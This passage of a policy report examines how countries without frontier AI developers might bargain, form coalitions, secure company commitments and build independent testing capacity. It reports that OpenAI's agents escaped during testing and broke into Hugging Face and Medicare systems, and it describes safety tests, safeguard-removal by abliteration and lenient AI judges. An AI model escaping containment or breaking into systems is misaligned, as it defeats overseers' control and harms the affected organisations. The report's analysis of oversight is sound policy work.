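| European Union | Yes, in a large market | Yes, shared with the United States | Some | Doubtful |
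| South Korea | Yes, in a smaller market | Yes, in memory | Some | Doubtful |
| Taiwan | No | Yes, in chip production | Little | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Singapore | No, only guidance | No | Little | Possibly |
| India | No, but a very large market | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Kenya | Only a draft | No | Little so far | Little technical capacity |
| Peru | No | No | Little so far | Little technical capacity |
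| Malawi | No | No | No | Little technical capacity |

Malawi has none of the four, and Peru and Kenya have little they could use today. Schwab and colleagues found no rules on general-purpose AI in South Africa, which had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April. South Africa could still pass some. Many of the world's poorer countries are probably closer to Malawi than to South Korea. They can vote in the UN General Assembly and refuse to help enforce rules that others have written, but neither would hurt a developer much.

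The term "middle powers" is misleading if it is taken to describe a single group. When Forethought proposes that middle powers trade chips for access, it means Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Schwab and colleagues use the same term for a sample that includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, because they study who writes rules for models built elsewhere. A claim about the bargaining power of middle powers can be plausible for the first list but plainly false for much of the second.

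Countries with bargaining power can use it in ways that help or hurt countries without it. If EU rules make a model safer in training, Malawians benefit without having bargained for it. But if Germany and Japan win guaranteed access to a model while computing power is scarce, a hospital in Malawi may have to wait longer to use it.

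## Coalitions of countries without frontier developers

Malawi has almost nothing to bargain with, and even Norway has little on its own. Such countries can still pool what they have. In 2026 some governments made joint demands, France proposed a common condition for selling AI in their markets, and a few began planning the computing power for advanced models of their own. They have made the most progress on joint demands, which are very easy for governments to make and for developers to ignore.

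### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On September 21, 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal about frontier AI. Støre said he was responding to concerns from people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

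- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
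- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The statement asks companies for "mandatory" tests, but only a government can require tests of every company, and the signatories did not promise to pass such a law. The request to governments is easier to meet. Twenty governments could start sharing incident reports with one another immediately, though they would have little to share until companies told them more. The request to UN members is the most ambitious, but it asks them only to "explore" an institution, which commits nobody to anything. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement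 neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds.

The proposed remedy also does not match the problem. The signatories ask for testing before deployment, citing AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. But the agents that reached Hugging Face and Medicare escaped during tests, so more testing would not have contained them. Stricter rules on how companies run tests and use models internally might have. A company's "transparent safety protocols" could include such rules but would not have to.

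The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports counted 21 countries, probably because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American country signed, and Singapore was the only signatory from East or Southeast Asia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

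The statement stayed open to other leaders. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting that Støre and Stubb held on October 28, so at least 11 of those countries were not among the first signatories. It is unclear how many of these newcomers have signed. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that Romania's foreign minister attended and offered his country's expertise. Experts from interested countries were to look next at ways to make AI safer and at possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

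### The countries that did not sign in September

The United States and China were absent, so none of the governments making the request to companies hosts a leading AI company. Britain, France, Japan and India were also absent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their absence mattered because each has a large market, and Britain and Japan also have AI safety institutes. None of the four is known to have given a public reason.

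British prime minister Andy Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He may have thought that a mediator should not start by signing a text that the United States and China had not joined. British policy is otherwise close to the Call. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the government is considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents.

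France pursued its own plan through the G7, which it chaired in 2026. Anne Le Hénanff, the digital minister, held two ministerial meetings in September and October to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for its own assessment. An anonymous White House official called the plan vaguely defined and expressed concern about unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying Politico Europe. France published a summary in its own name on October 20 and planned to try again in December. In the meantime, President Emmanuel Macron invited companies and a wider group of countries to Paris.

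Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined that meeting on November 9. She supported more exchanges on risk assessment and offered the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This suggests Japan is more comfortable sharing methods for assessing risk than adopting common rules for monitoring models.

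India was not among the first signatories in Paris either. Later in November it voted for the Russian-drafted UN resolution on AI, which the EU and the United States opposed. One vote is limited evidence of Indian policy, but it suggests that India is not waiting for a European-led group to represent it.

### What companies promised in Paris

About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting, many of them by video. Companies signed the resulting declaration alongside governments. The Government of the Netherlands published the full text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

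The Dutch version lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to the French communiqué described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Dutch list may therefore include three countries that attended without signing, or those three may have signed slightly later.

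The table shows what the developers accepted. Governments and researchers share some of these commitments.

| Subject | What developers accepted | Conditions and gaps | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | To help establish a common one | No deadline | Nobody named |
| Test results | To publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and a shared public repository | No definition of "non-sensitive" | Nobody named |
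| Safety standards | To comply strictly with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize | Applies only where such standards exist | Those authorities, with independent evaluators |
| Disclosure | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline or level of detail | Nobody named |
| Outside evaluation | To support qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices | The evaluators, if the company lets them in |
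| Shutdown | To have mechanisms that can shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" | Nobody named |
| Removal of safeguards | To acknowledge the risk | No action required | Nobody named |
| Internal governance | To work on a clear structure with adequate resources | No deadline | "Independent oversight", with no details |
| Incidents | To share information, and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | No deadline for warnings and no list of recipients | Nobody named |

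The promise on shutdown is probably the most useful because it covers training and internal use, the stages that foreign governments find hardest to reach and that the Call for Control does not mention. But a developer can't shut down an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, and it may lose control of an agent that has moved to other people's computers. The promise also doesn't specify when a company has to use the shutdown mechanism. OpenAI could already stop its agents in June, but it did not know that one of them was inside a Medicare server.

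The commitment on safety standards is the strongest on paper, because it promises "strict compliance" under official oversight. But the declaration does not settle which country's authorities count. If OpenAI answers only to American authorities, it has promised little, since the United States has no general safety standards for frontier models. If it also answers to the authorities of every signatory where it sells, Canada or Norway could set a standard and hold the company to its commitment. A government could find out which reading OpenAI accepts by setting a standard and checking whether the company complies.

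The declaration's conditions on outside evaluation let a company refuse if it decides that an evaluation is not appropriate, that the risk is too small, or that its existing arrangements are enough. The wording on incidents would not have helped Australia much either, because it does not rule out a delay like the four weeks OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach after recording it.

The clause on removing safeguards mentions abliteration, a technique for editing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers agreed that open-weight models have benefits and that abliteration is a risk, but they did not agree to do anything about that risk. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and other signatories release open weights, so a firmer clause would have been a greater burden on them than on Anthropic.

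Governments also committed to offering secure channels through which employees and others can report serious risks without retaliation. They recognized the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Such a law could have answered one of Australia's questions, but the governments had only recognized the need for it.

Libnanews reports that the French communiqué set no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The absence of some major developers may matter as much as these omissions. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer appears on the first lists. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only signatories that clearly train frontier models. By late November Macron was claiming that 18 heads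 of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, so one or two more companies may have joined.

### Dealing with companies directly

In October the United States declined to join a G7 group on testing and incidents. France got around this refusal by talking directly with developers, and in November two leading American developers signed a text on the same subjects. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign.

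Companies can also promise things that a foreign government could not easily impose, such as a way to shut down a model that is still in training. Employees, journalists and customers can then check the company's conduct against its public promise. In many countries, regulators can act against businesses that mislead customers about their practices, so a false safety claim might have legal consequences even though the declaration has none.

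But a company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and its home government can overrule the company, as the June order on Fable 5 showed.

It is also risky to let companies help write the rules they are supposed to follow. The conditions in the Paris text suit developers well, though it is unclear who asked for them. In June, Sam Altman warned G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, and five months later his company signed alongside governments.

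A voluntary agreement can also reward the companies that stay out. If OpenAI delays a model for outside evaluation and Google does not, Google may win the customers. This makes it hard for even sincere signatories to do anything expensive. Governments therefore seem likely to get information and inexpensive safeguards from direct talks, but not limits that would slow a company down. They could make some promises firmer by writing them into their contracts to buy AI. A company that broke a promise about shutdown would then risk losing at least those sales.

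### Admitting only models that pass agreed tests

Macron suggested a tougher approach in a video message to a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in late November. He argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This condition would be easy to meet, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed the principles. Under a more demanding version, participating governments would prohibit the sale of models that had not passed agreed tests. They would choose the tests and the passing scores, and accept one another's results so that developers did not have to repeat the tests in every country.

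Governments have done something similar with ships. A ship is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and some of those countries inspect badly. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control to inspect foreign ships against common standards, share the results and detain dangerous vessels. Owners who wanted to trade with Europe then had to meet those standards whatever flag their ships flew. This precedent is encouraging, but the standards came from international conventions that many of the flag states had already accepted. Neither the United States nor China has accepted any such standard for frontier models.

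In an invented example, a developer has worldwide sales of $60 billion a year, and passing the coalition's tests would cost it $6 billion a year. If it refuses, it loses all its sales in the coalition's countries. It therefore complies only if those countries account for more than 10 percent of its sales. Each of the five countries accounts for 4 percent.

| Countries acting together | Share of sales | Sales at risk each year | What the developer does |
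|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $2.4 billion | Leaves |
| 2 | 8% | $4.8 billion | Leaves |
| 3 | 12% | $7.2 billion | Complies |
| 4 | 16% | $9.6 billion | Complies |
| 5 | 20% | $12 billion | Complies |

A country acting alone would fail to make the developer comply, because the developer would save $3.6 billion by leaving that country. If all five countries pooled their markets instead of passing separate laws with separate tests, they would succeed, because the developer would lose $6 billion more by leaving than by complying.

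The result depends heavily on how profit and compliance costs are counted. The table treats every dollar of sales as profit. If half of each dollar goes to chips and electricity for serving customers, the coalition needs more than 20 percent of sales, and the five countries fall just short. But compliance may be mostly a one-time cost, such as training a safeguard into the model. If the developer paid $6 billion once and looked three years ahead, it would compare that with $180 billion of sales. The threshold would then be about 3.3 percent, and any one of the five countries could succeed alone.

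Sales in member countries also matter far more than the number of members. Iceland and Moldova add two members to the Call for Control but hardly any revenue, while Britain, France, Japan and India would add much more. A country like Malawi would add almost nothing to the threat but would probably still get the safer model if the threat worked.

### Defection, retaliation and lost access

That benefit to outsiders also gives members a reason to leave. In the illustration, three countries are enough, so any one of the five could drop out and still get the safer model. The developer might offer a country a data center or cheap access for its schools in return for leaving. Two countries could accept such offers without harming the rest, but if a third followed, the coalition would collapse. The European Union is better protected against this than a loose group of states because its AI Act binds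 all 27 members, so none can exempt itself in exchange for such an offer.

The developer's home government can also break up the coalition. Suppose each of the five countries values the safer model at $1 billion a year, and the home government threatens tariffs that would cost each of them $1.5 billion. Every member would then do better to leave. The home government only needs three to leave, so it could threaten just three. The other two could in principle pay each of those three $500 million to make up the difference and still be better off, but governments rarely make payments like that. If the threat covered all five, every member would lose by staying, so none could fund the compensation.

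The US government could also make it impossible for developers to comply. An order like the one in June would bar foreign testers from examining a model, so the model could not pass a foreign test even if its developer were willing. China could do much the same by refusing to let outsiders examine its companies' models.

If the developer does leave, people in the coalition's countries lose access to the model, and their cyber agencies would probably be hurt most. Competition between developers reduces this risk. If Google passed the tests and OpenAI refused to take them, the members would still have a frontier model, and OpenAI would lose customers to Google. But if the US government ordered every American company to refuse, the members would be left with Chinese and other non-American models, which would have to pass the same tests.

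Some governments may also hope to get access by staying on good terms with Washington. In June, after the United States had cut off foreign users, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use restricted American models. A government that wants a place in such a scheme has good reason not to threaten American companies. But Macron warned at the same summit that American firms could lose value if the United States switched access on and off, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Frequent shutdowns can hurt American firms even while the hope of an exemption divides their foreign customers.

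A coalition could make all this less likely by starting with a cheap requirement, such as having developers warn every member of a serious incident within 72 hours. Complying would cost developers far less than $6 billion, so a much smaller share of their sales would be enough to make it worthwhile. Washington would also find it difficult to present the rule as an attack on American companies, at least if it also applied to the French developer Mistral.

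### Building a frontier model together

A coalition with its own frontier model would not have to ask Washington for access. Anton Leicht estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five large American cloud and platform companies were expected to invest in 2026. Ten countries sharing it equally would each pay $12.5 billion a year. The estimate is very rough, but even half of it would be a large sum for governments that are also raising military spending.

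The idea predates the June order. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a joint effort in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) said that countries that could neither build frontier models nor get the hardware to train them would have to choose between dependence and weakness. In the autumn of 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. Macron had promised in June to spend more on French AI in case cooperation with the United States broke down.

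The most concrete European plan came on December 2, when Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought together eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii* reports that Mistral and ASML are to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI* describes their project as a large cloud provider with the resources to train such models. Most of the other projects concern chips, aircraft, factories and sensors, so the program is mainly industrial. It could supply the computing power for a shared frontier model, but the governments have not announced plans to build one.

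The money announced so far is also much less than Leicht's estimate. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion in total. The European Commission's InvestAI program aims for €200 billion, but that figure combines public and private money for research, infrastructure and the use of AI across the EU. Only €20 billion was for a fund to build large computing centers that could train advanced models, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*.

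Even $500 billion would not make the coalition fully independent. It would probably train its model on Nvidia chips, which the United States can stop Nvidia from exporting. The coalition could use Dutch chip-making machines as leverage, but those also depend on American technology. But once it had trained a model, nobody could take the weights away, and its engineers would have learned how to train the next one.

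That practical knowledge is a good reason for the project even if the model is never the best in the world. Staff who have trained a large model can better judge whether OpenAI's safety test was any good. The participating governments would also host a developer, which would give Washington and Beijing more reason to include them in an agreement on limits.

The main objection is that another competitor would make the race more dangerous. Leading companies might test less if they thought a well-funded public project was catching up, and the ministers funding it would want results. The earlier invented example of two developers, each with a 5 percent yearly chance of a serious cross-border failure, illustrates the effect. Without a newcomer, the yearly chance of at least one failure is 9.8 percent. A very careful third developer, with a risk of 1 percent, would raise it to 10.7 percent. If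 the extra competition also pushed each of the other two up to 6 percent, the total would be 12.5 percent. But if the newcomer's methods and diplomacy brought each of them down to 4 percent, the total would be 8.8 percent. The newcomer's own carefulness therefore matters less than its effect on the existing developers.

A coalition could avoid the race by staying behind the frontier, for example by training only models no more capable than those already on sale. Such models would put little pressure on OpenAI or Alibaba and would serve ministries, schools and hospitals well enough. But the need for independence is greatest in cyber defense, where a model several months behind may be too weak. A government that wants its own model for that purpose has to join the race to some extent, and it would be asking American and Chinese developers for restraint while trying to catch up with them. Jetten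 and Stubb are already close to that position, since both signed the Call for Control in September and attended the December meeting in Paris.

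## The capacity to test models independently

Of the 20 countries that called in September for companies to give qualified evaluators access, only Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore have their own institute in the international network that tests advanced AI. Eight more belong to the EU, whose AI Office is a member of the network. The other eight, including Norway, which helped launch the appeal, have no testing body in it.

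A government that cannot test a model itself has to rely on the developer's claims about it. Suppose a company tells officials in Nairobi that its new model refuses to help with fraud. One official asks whether it also refuses in Kiswahili, and the company says the results are similar. She has no evidence of her own to check this against. If a Kenyan institute had tested the model with a few hundred fraud requests in Kiswahili, she could show the company which ones worked, ask for a fix before the launch, and warn Kenya's banks if the company didn't provide one. According to the UN's scientific panel, most countries lack the expertise for such testing.

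### What independent testing takes

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgment and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and keep testing as new models appear. In practice this takes six things:

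- Access before release. A test that starts on launch day can help buyers, but it comes too late to affect the launch. Sending a model questions and reading its answers is enough for many tests, while others require access to its internal workings.
- Skilled staff. A tester who can't get the best out of a model may report that it is unable to do something a determined criminal could make it do.
- Computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's view that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because cheap ones can miss what a model is capable of.
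- Secure facilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare during the company's own tests. An institute with weaker isolation could cause the kind of incident it exists to prevent.
- Test sets in local languages, checked by people who know local conditions. Canadian testers in one joint exercise found that a question meant to tempt a model into violating copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't work for Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.
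- The right to publish. Adan and colleagues looked at the company programs that gave African researchers free access to models or computers, and found that none of the commercial ones made public its rules on what researchers may publish.

Some useful testing is cheap. South African universities built and tested a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages using their own computers, some rented ones and volunteers. Adan and colleagues rate that project's independence as high. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study of medical AI that ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Researchers in Spain did all the design and analysis, although the African hospitals would not have needed expensive hardware to take part in that work. Neither project tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and none of the 12 African projects in Adan and colleagues'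 study documents access to any model before its release.

### Institutes in Britain, Singapore, Kenya and India

In a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute calls itself the world's "largest and best-funded team" working on advanced AI risks. The claim is plausible, since the institute has more than 100 technical staff and the Centre for Future Generations' undated overview, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, puts its secured funding at £100 million until 2030. Its access to models began with voluntary promises in 2023. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise that Britain could test their models before release.

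Singapore gave the job to an existing body instead of founding a new one. Its institute has helped lead all three of the network's published joint exercises and runs tests with its own open-source software, Moonshot. But Singapore's government had no direct access to Mythos Preview, so a government that is good at testing can evidently still lack access to the models that worry it most.

Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. Each of the last two joint reports credits four Kenyans as authors, compared with 12 Singaporeans. Domestic money to expand this capacity is hard to find because most AI research funding in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026).

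Kenya may soon have more legal power to inspect AI systems than technical capacity to do so. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya moves to create AI watchdog* describes a bill that would let an AI commissioner compel testimony and inspect AI systems in companies and public bodies. The commissioner's office would be independent in its functions, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026). The commissioner could examine how a bank in Mombasa uses a chatbot, but examining the underlying model, on a server in the United States, would require the developer's cooperation and Kenyan staff with the skills to evaluate it.

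In January 2025, India announced an AI safety institute designed as a hub that works with universities and other partners. It has not joined the international network. No Indian institute took part when the network tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

### Has a test changed a release?

The British and American institutes have the clearest record of testing frontier models before release. In late 2024 they published joint pre-launch tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Britain's institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

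Their findings have changed safeguards. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that British testers had reported weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had made fixes in response. There appears to be no public case of an institute's finding stopping a launch. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led to the June order on Fable 5.

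This record is weaker than supporters of testing might hope, but a safeguard repaired before launch protects users in every country. An institute also has more influence if someone can act on its findings. The EU's AI Office can both test a model and restrict its sale, a combination of powers that Britain's institute lacks.

### The network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and the United States was the first chair, according to the Kenya News Agency. China is not a member, and neither is any Latin American country.

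During 2025 the United States and Britain wanted to drop "Safety" from the network's name, as they had from the names of their own institutes. The Americans suggested "Standards" and the British "Security", while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep "Safety", according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In December the members settled on International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which uses none of the three words. Britain became coordinator at the same time, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name commits members to measuring AI without specifying the purpose of the measurements, though it would be easy to read too much into a name.

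The American role has varied. The US institute helped lead the first joint exercise, gave only some input on the second and did not take part in the third. It then hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every member presumably does the same for its own country, but most of the companies whose models other members want to test are American.

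In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute also advised testers with little money to settle first which decision a test will inform, then start with quick checks. This will help a small institute use its time well, but the guidance doesn't give it access to unreleased models.

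### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight | One closed and one open-weight, both unnamed |
| Tests | Three existing benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm, plus a cybersecurity part | 156 tasks per language for AI agents on fraud and data leaks, plus a cybersecurity part |
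| Languages | 14 in one of the benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Main result | Much better scores in English than in Yoruba and Swahili | Safeguards somewhat weaker outside English | Agents often behaved unsafely, with no consistent pattern by language |

Adan and colleagues checked the reports for what each institute had done and found that the leaders ran the models in every exercise. Australia also ran its own tests in the last two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests.

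Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the second, its staff checked and analyzed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which extended the testing to risks that matter in Kenya. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the guides for scoring them, and there is no record in the reports of Kenya running a model.

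Adan and colleagues see this as participation without control. Two of them work for the Centre for AI Security and Access, so they may be inclined to favor wider access, but they publish the evidence behind each rating. They also report that Canada has no recorded model runs, which complicates their case because Canada is far richer than Kenya. Both countries may simply have agreed to do the language work, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody ran the models.

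A more direct problem for buyers is that the reports anonymise results. In February 2025 one of the two models did up to 31 percentage points worse than the other in Kiswahili, depending on the kind of harm. The report names both models but does not show which results belong to which, so a Kenyan ministry could not use it to choose between them, even though the choice matters a great deal.

### Are safeguards weaker in languages with little training data?

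Studies from before 2025 found that models gave harmful answers more often in such languages. The newer evidence is milder and less tidy.

In the February 2025 exercise, human reviewers accepted an answer if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports average acceptance rates of 85.1 percent for one model and 73.7 percent for the other. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Even Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training data, lagged behind English. But on privacy, English did worse than several other languages.

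Some results were much worse than the averages. When users tried to talk the models out of their instructions, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

With 699 prompts and an acceptance rate of 85 percent, chance alone would move the result by about 3 points either way, so a gap of 10 points is probably real. But the Cantonese testers used only 148 prompts, most results come from a single run, and some of the translations were poor.

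The July exercise tested agents that could use tools such as email or a bank account. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the other about 23 percent. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only one of the models did better in English, and the ranking of languages varied by type of risk. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40 percent, chance could move a result by about 8 points either way, so the exercise could have missed a modest gap between languages. Agents could also fail a task by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, so a failure was not always dangerous.

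Large tests often use a second AI model as a judge because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The most important finding for local testing is that in July the judges' scores differed from those of human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient. A company that relied on such a judge to score its Kiswahili tests could easily conclude that its model was safer than it is, and would need a Kiswahili speaker to catch the error.

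The published joint exercises all tested models that are now old. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues looked for later ones and found none, so these exercises can't show how Fable 5 behaves in Kiswahili.

### Regional centers, shared staff and published results

Most countries will never have a hundred technical staff testing AI, so it makes sense for them to share testing resources. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) propose that regions accept one another's testing tools. They argue that it is easy to add poorer countries to a list of signatories, and that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models themselves.

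In 2013 regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia set an encouraging precedent when they began assessing new drugs together under the name ZaZiBoNa. They divide up the scientific work and discuss the results, and then each country makes its own decision. An African center for testing AI could work the same way, with Kenyans leading on Kiswahili and Nigerians on Hausa. But it couldn't count on the same access to companies' data, because an AI company can usually start selling without showing African regulators anything, whereas a drug company has to submit its data if it wants to sell in the ZaZiBoNa countries.

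A regional center could also recreate the problem it was meant to solve. If it were in Nairobi and Kenyans ran all the models, Malawians might end up checking translations for Kenya, as Kenyans have done for Singapore. Adan and colleagues suggest conditions that would prevent this. Each participant would lead at least one group of tests, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models on written terms lasting several years. Each could also publish separately and keep using the test sets it had helped to build. Readers can check most of these conditions against an exercise's published report, so the conditions are more useful than a general promise of partnership.

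Governments could pool staff instead of facilities. For example, two Kenyan testers who spent a year at the British institute might work on unreleased models without any weights leaving the developer's servers. They would learn a lot, but confidentiality rules might stop them from telling the Kenyan government what they had found.

Publishing results by model and language would help the most countries for the least money. Malawi, for example, could use a table of scores without employing any testers. But a detailed account of a weakness also helps criminals, and developers may train future models on published test questions. Canada's institute recommends sharing as much as possible while holding back sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons. The institute could give developers a few weeks to fix a weakness before publishing the score. Companies would probably resist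 being named in bad results, but a government could make publication a condition of buying their models.

### Would wider access be dangerous or slow?

Every additional tester could leak a password or a way around the safeguards. The risk is greatest with versions that have the safeguards switched off, which testers use to find out what a model can do. This is a good reason to limit some tests to very few people, but not to refuse all the others. To find out whether a model helps with fraud in Kiswahili, a tester needs only the ordinary product a few weeks before release, running on the company's own computers. Testing whether it helps with biological weapons requires rare expertise and secret material, and Kenya would lose little by leaving that to others.

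Testing agents requires extra care because they can do damage during the test. The July 2025 exercise used imitation tools in its fraud and data-leak tests, so no real money moved when an agent "transferred" stolen funds. A new institute could safely start with imitation tools and wait to test agents on live systems until it had proper isolation.

Companies also worry about delay. If ten institutes each took two weeks, one after another, they would delay a launch by 20 weeks. If they all worked in the same two weeks, the delay would be two weeks, or nothing if the company was already waiting for its own tests to finish. The company would still have to answer questions from ten teams, though the institutes could reduce that work by agreeing on one set of questions. Some repetition is useful. In 2025, Japan and Australia reran some of Singapore's tests to see whether a different computer setup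 changed the results. If a tester finds something serious, it is also worth delaying the launch while the company fixes it.

### Could a few institutes test for everyone?

It would be much cheaper for two or three strong institutes to do all the testing and share the results. Britain's is the obvious candidate. Its technical leaders have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. That experience makes the institute good at its job, but it could also make an official in Nairobi wonder whether the British would tell her about a weakness that their intelligence services found useful. An official in Beijing would have little doubt that they wouldn't.

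The American institute would have more trouble being believed. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be correct, but it came from the government of the country where DeepSeek's main competitors are based. A Chinese institute that criticized Anthropic would face the same suspicion in Washington. Countries that use both American and Chinese models would have two sets of results and little basis for choosing between them.

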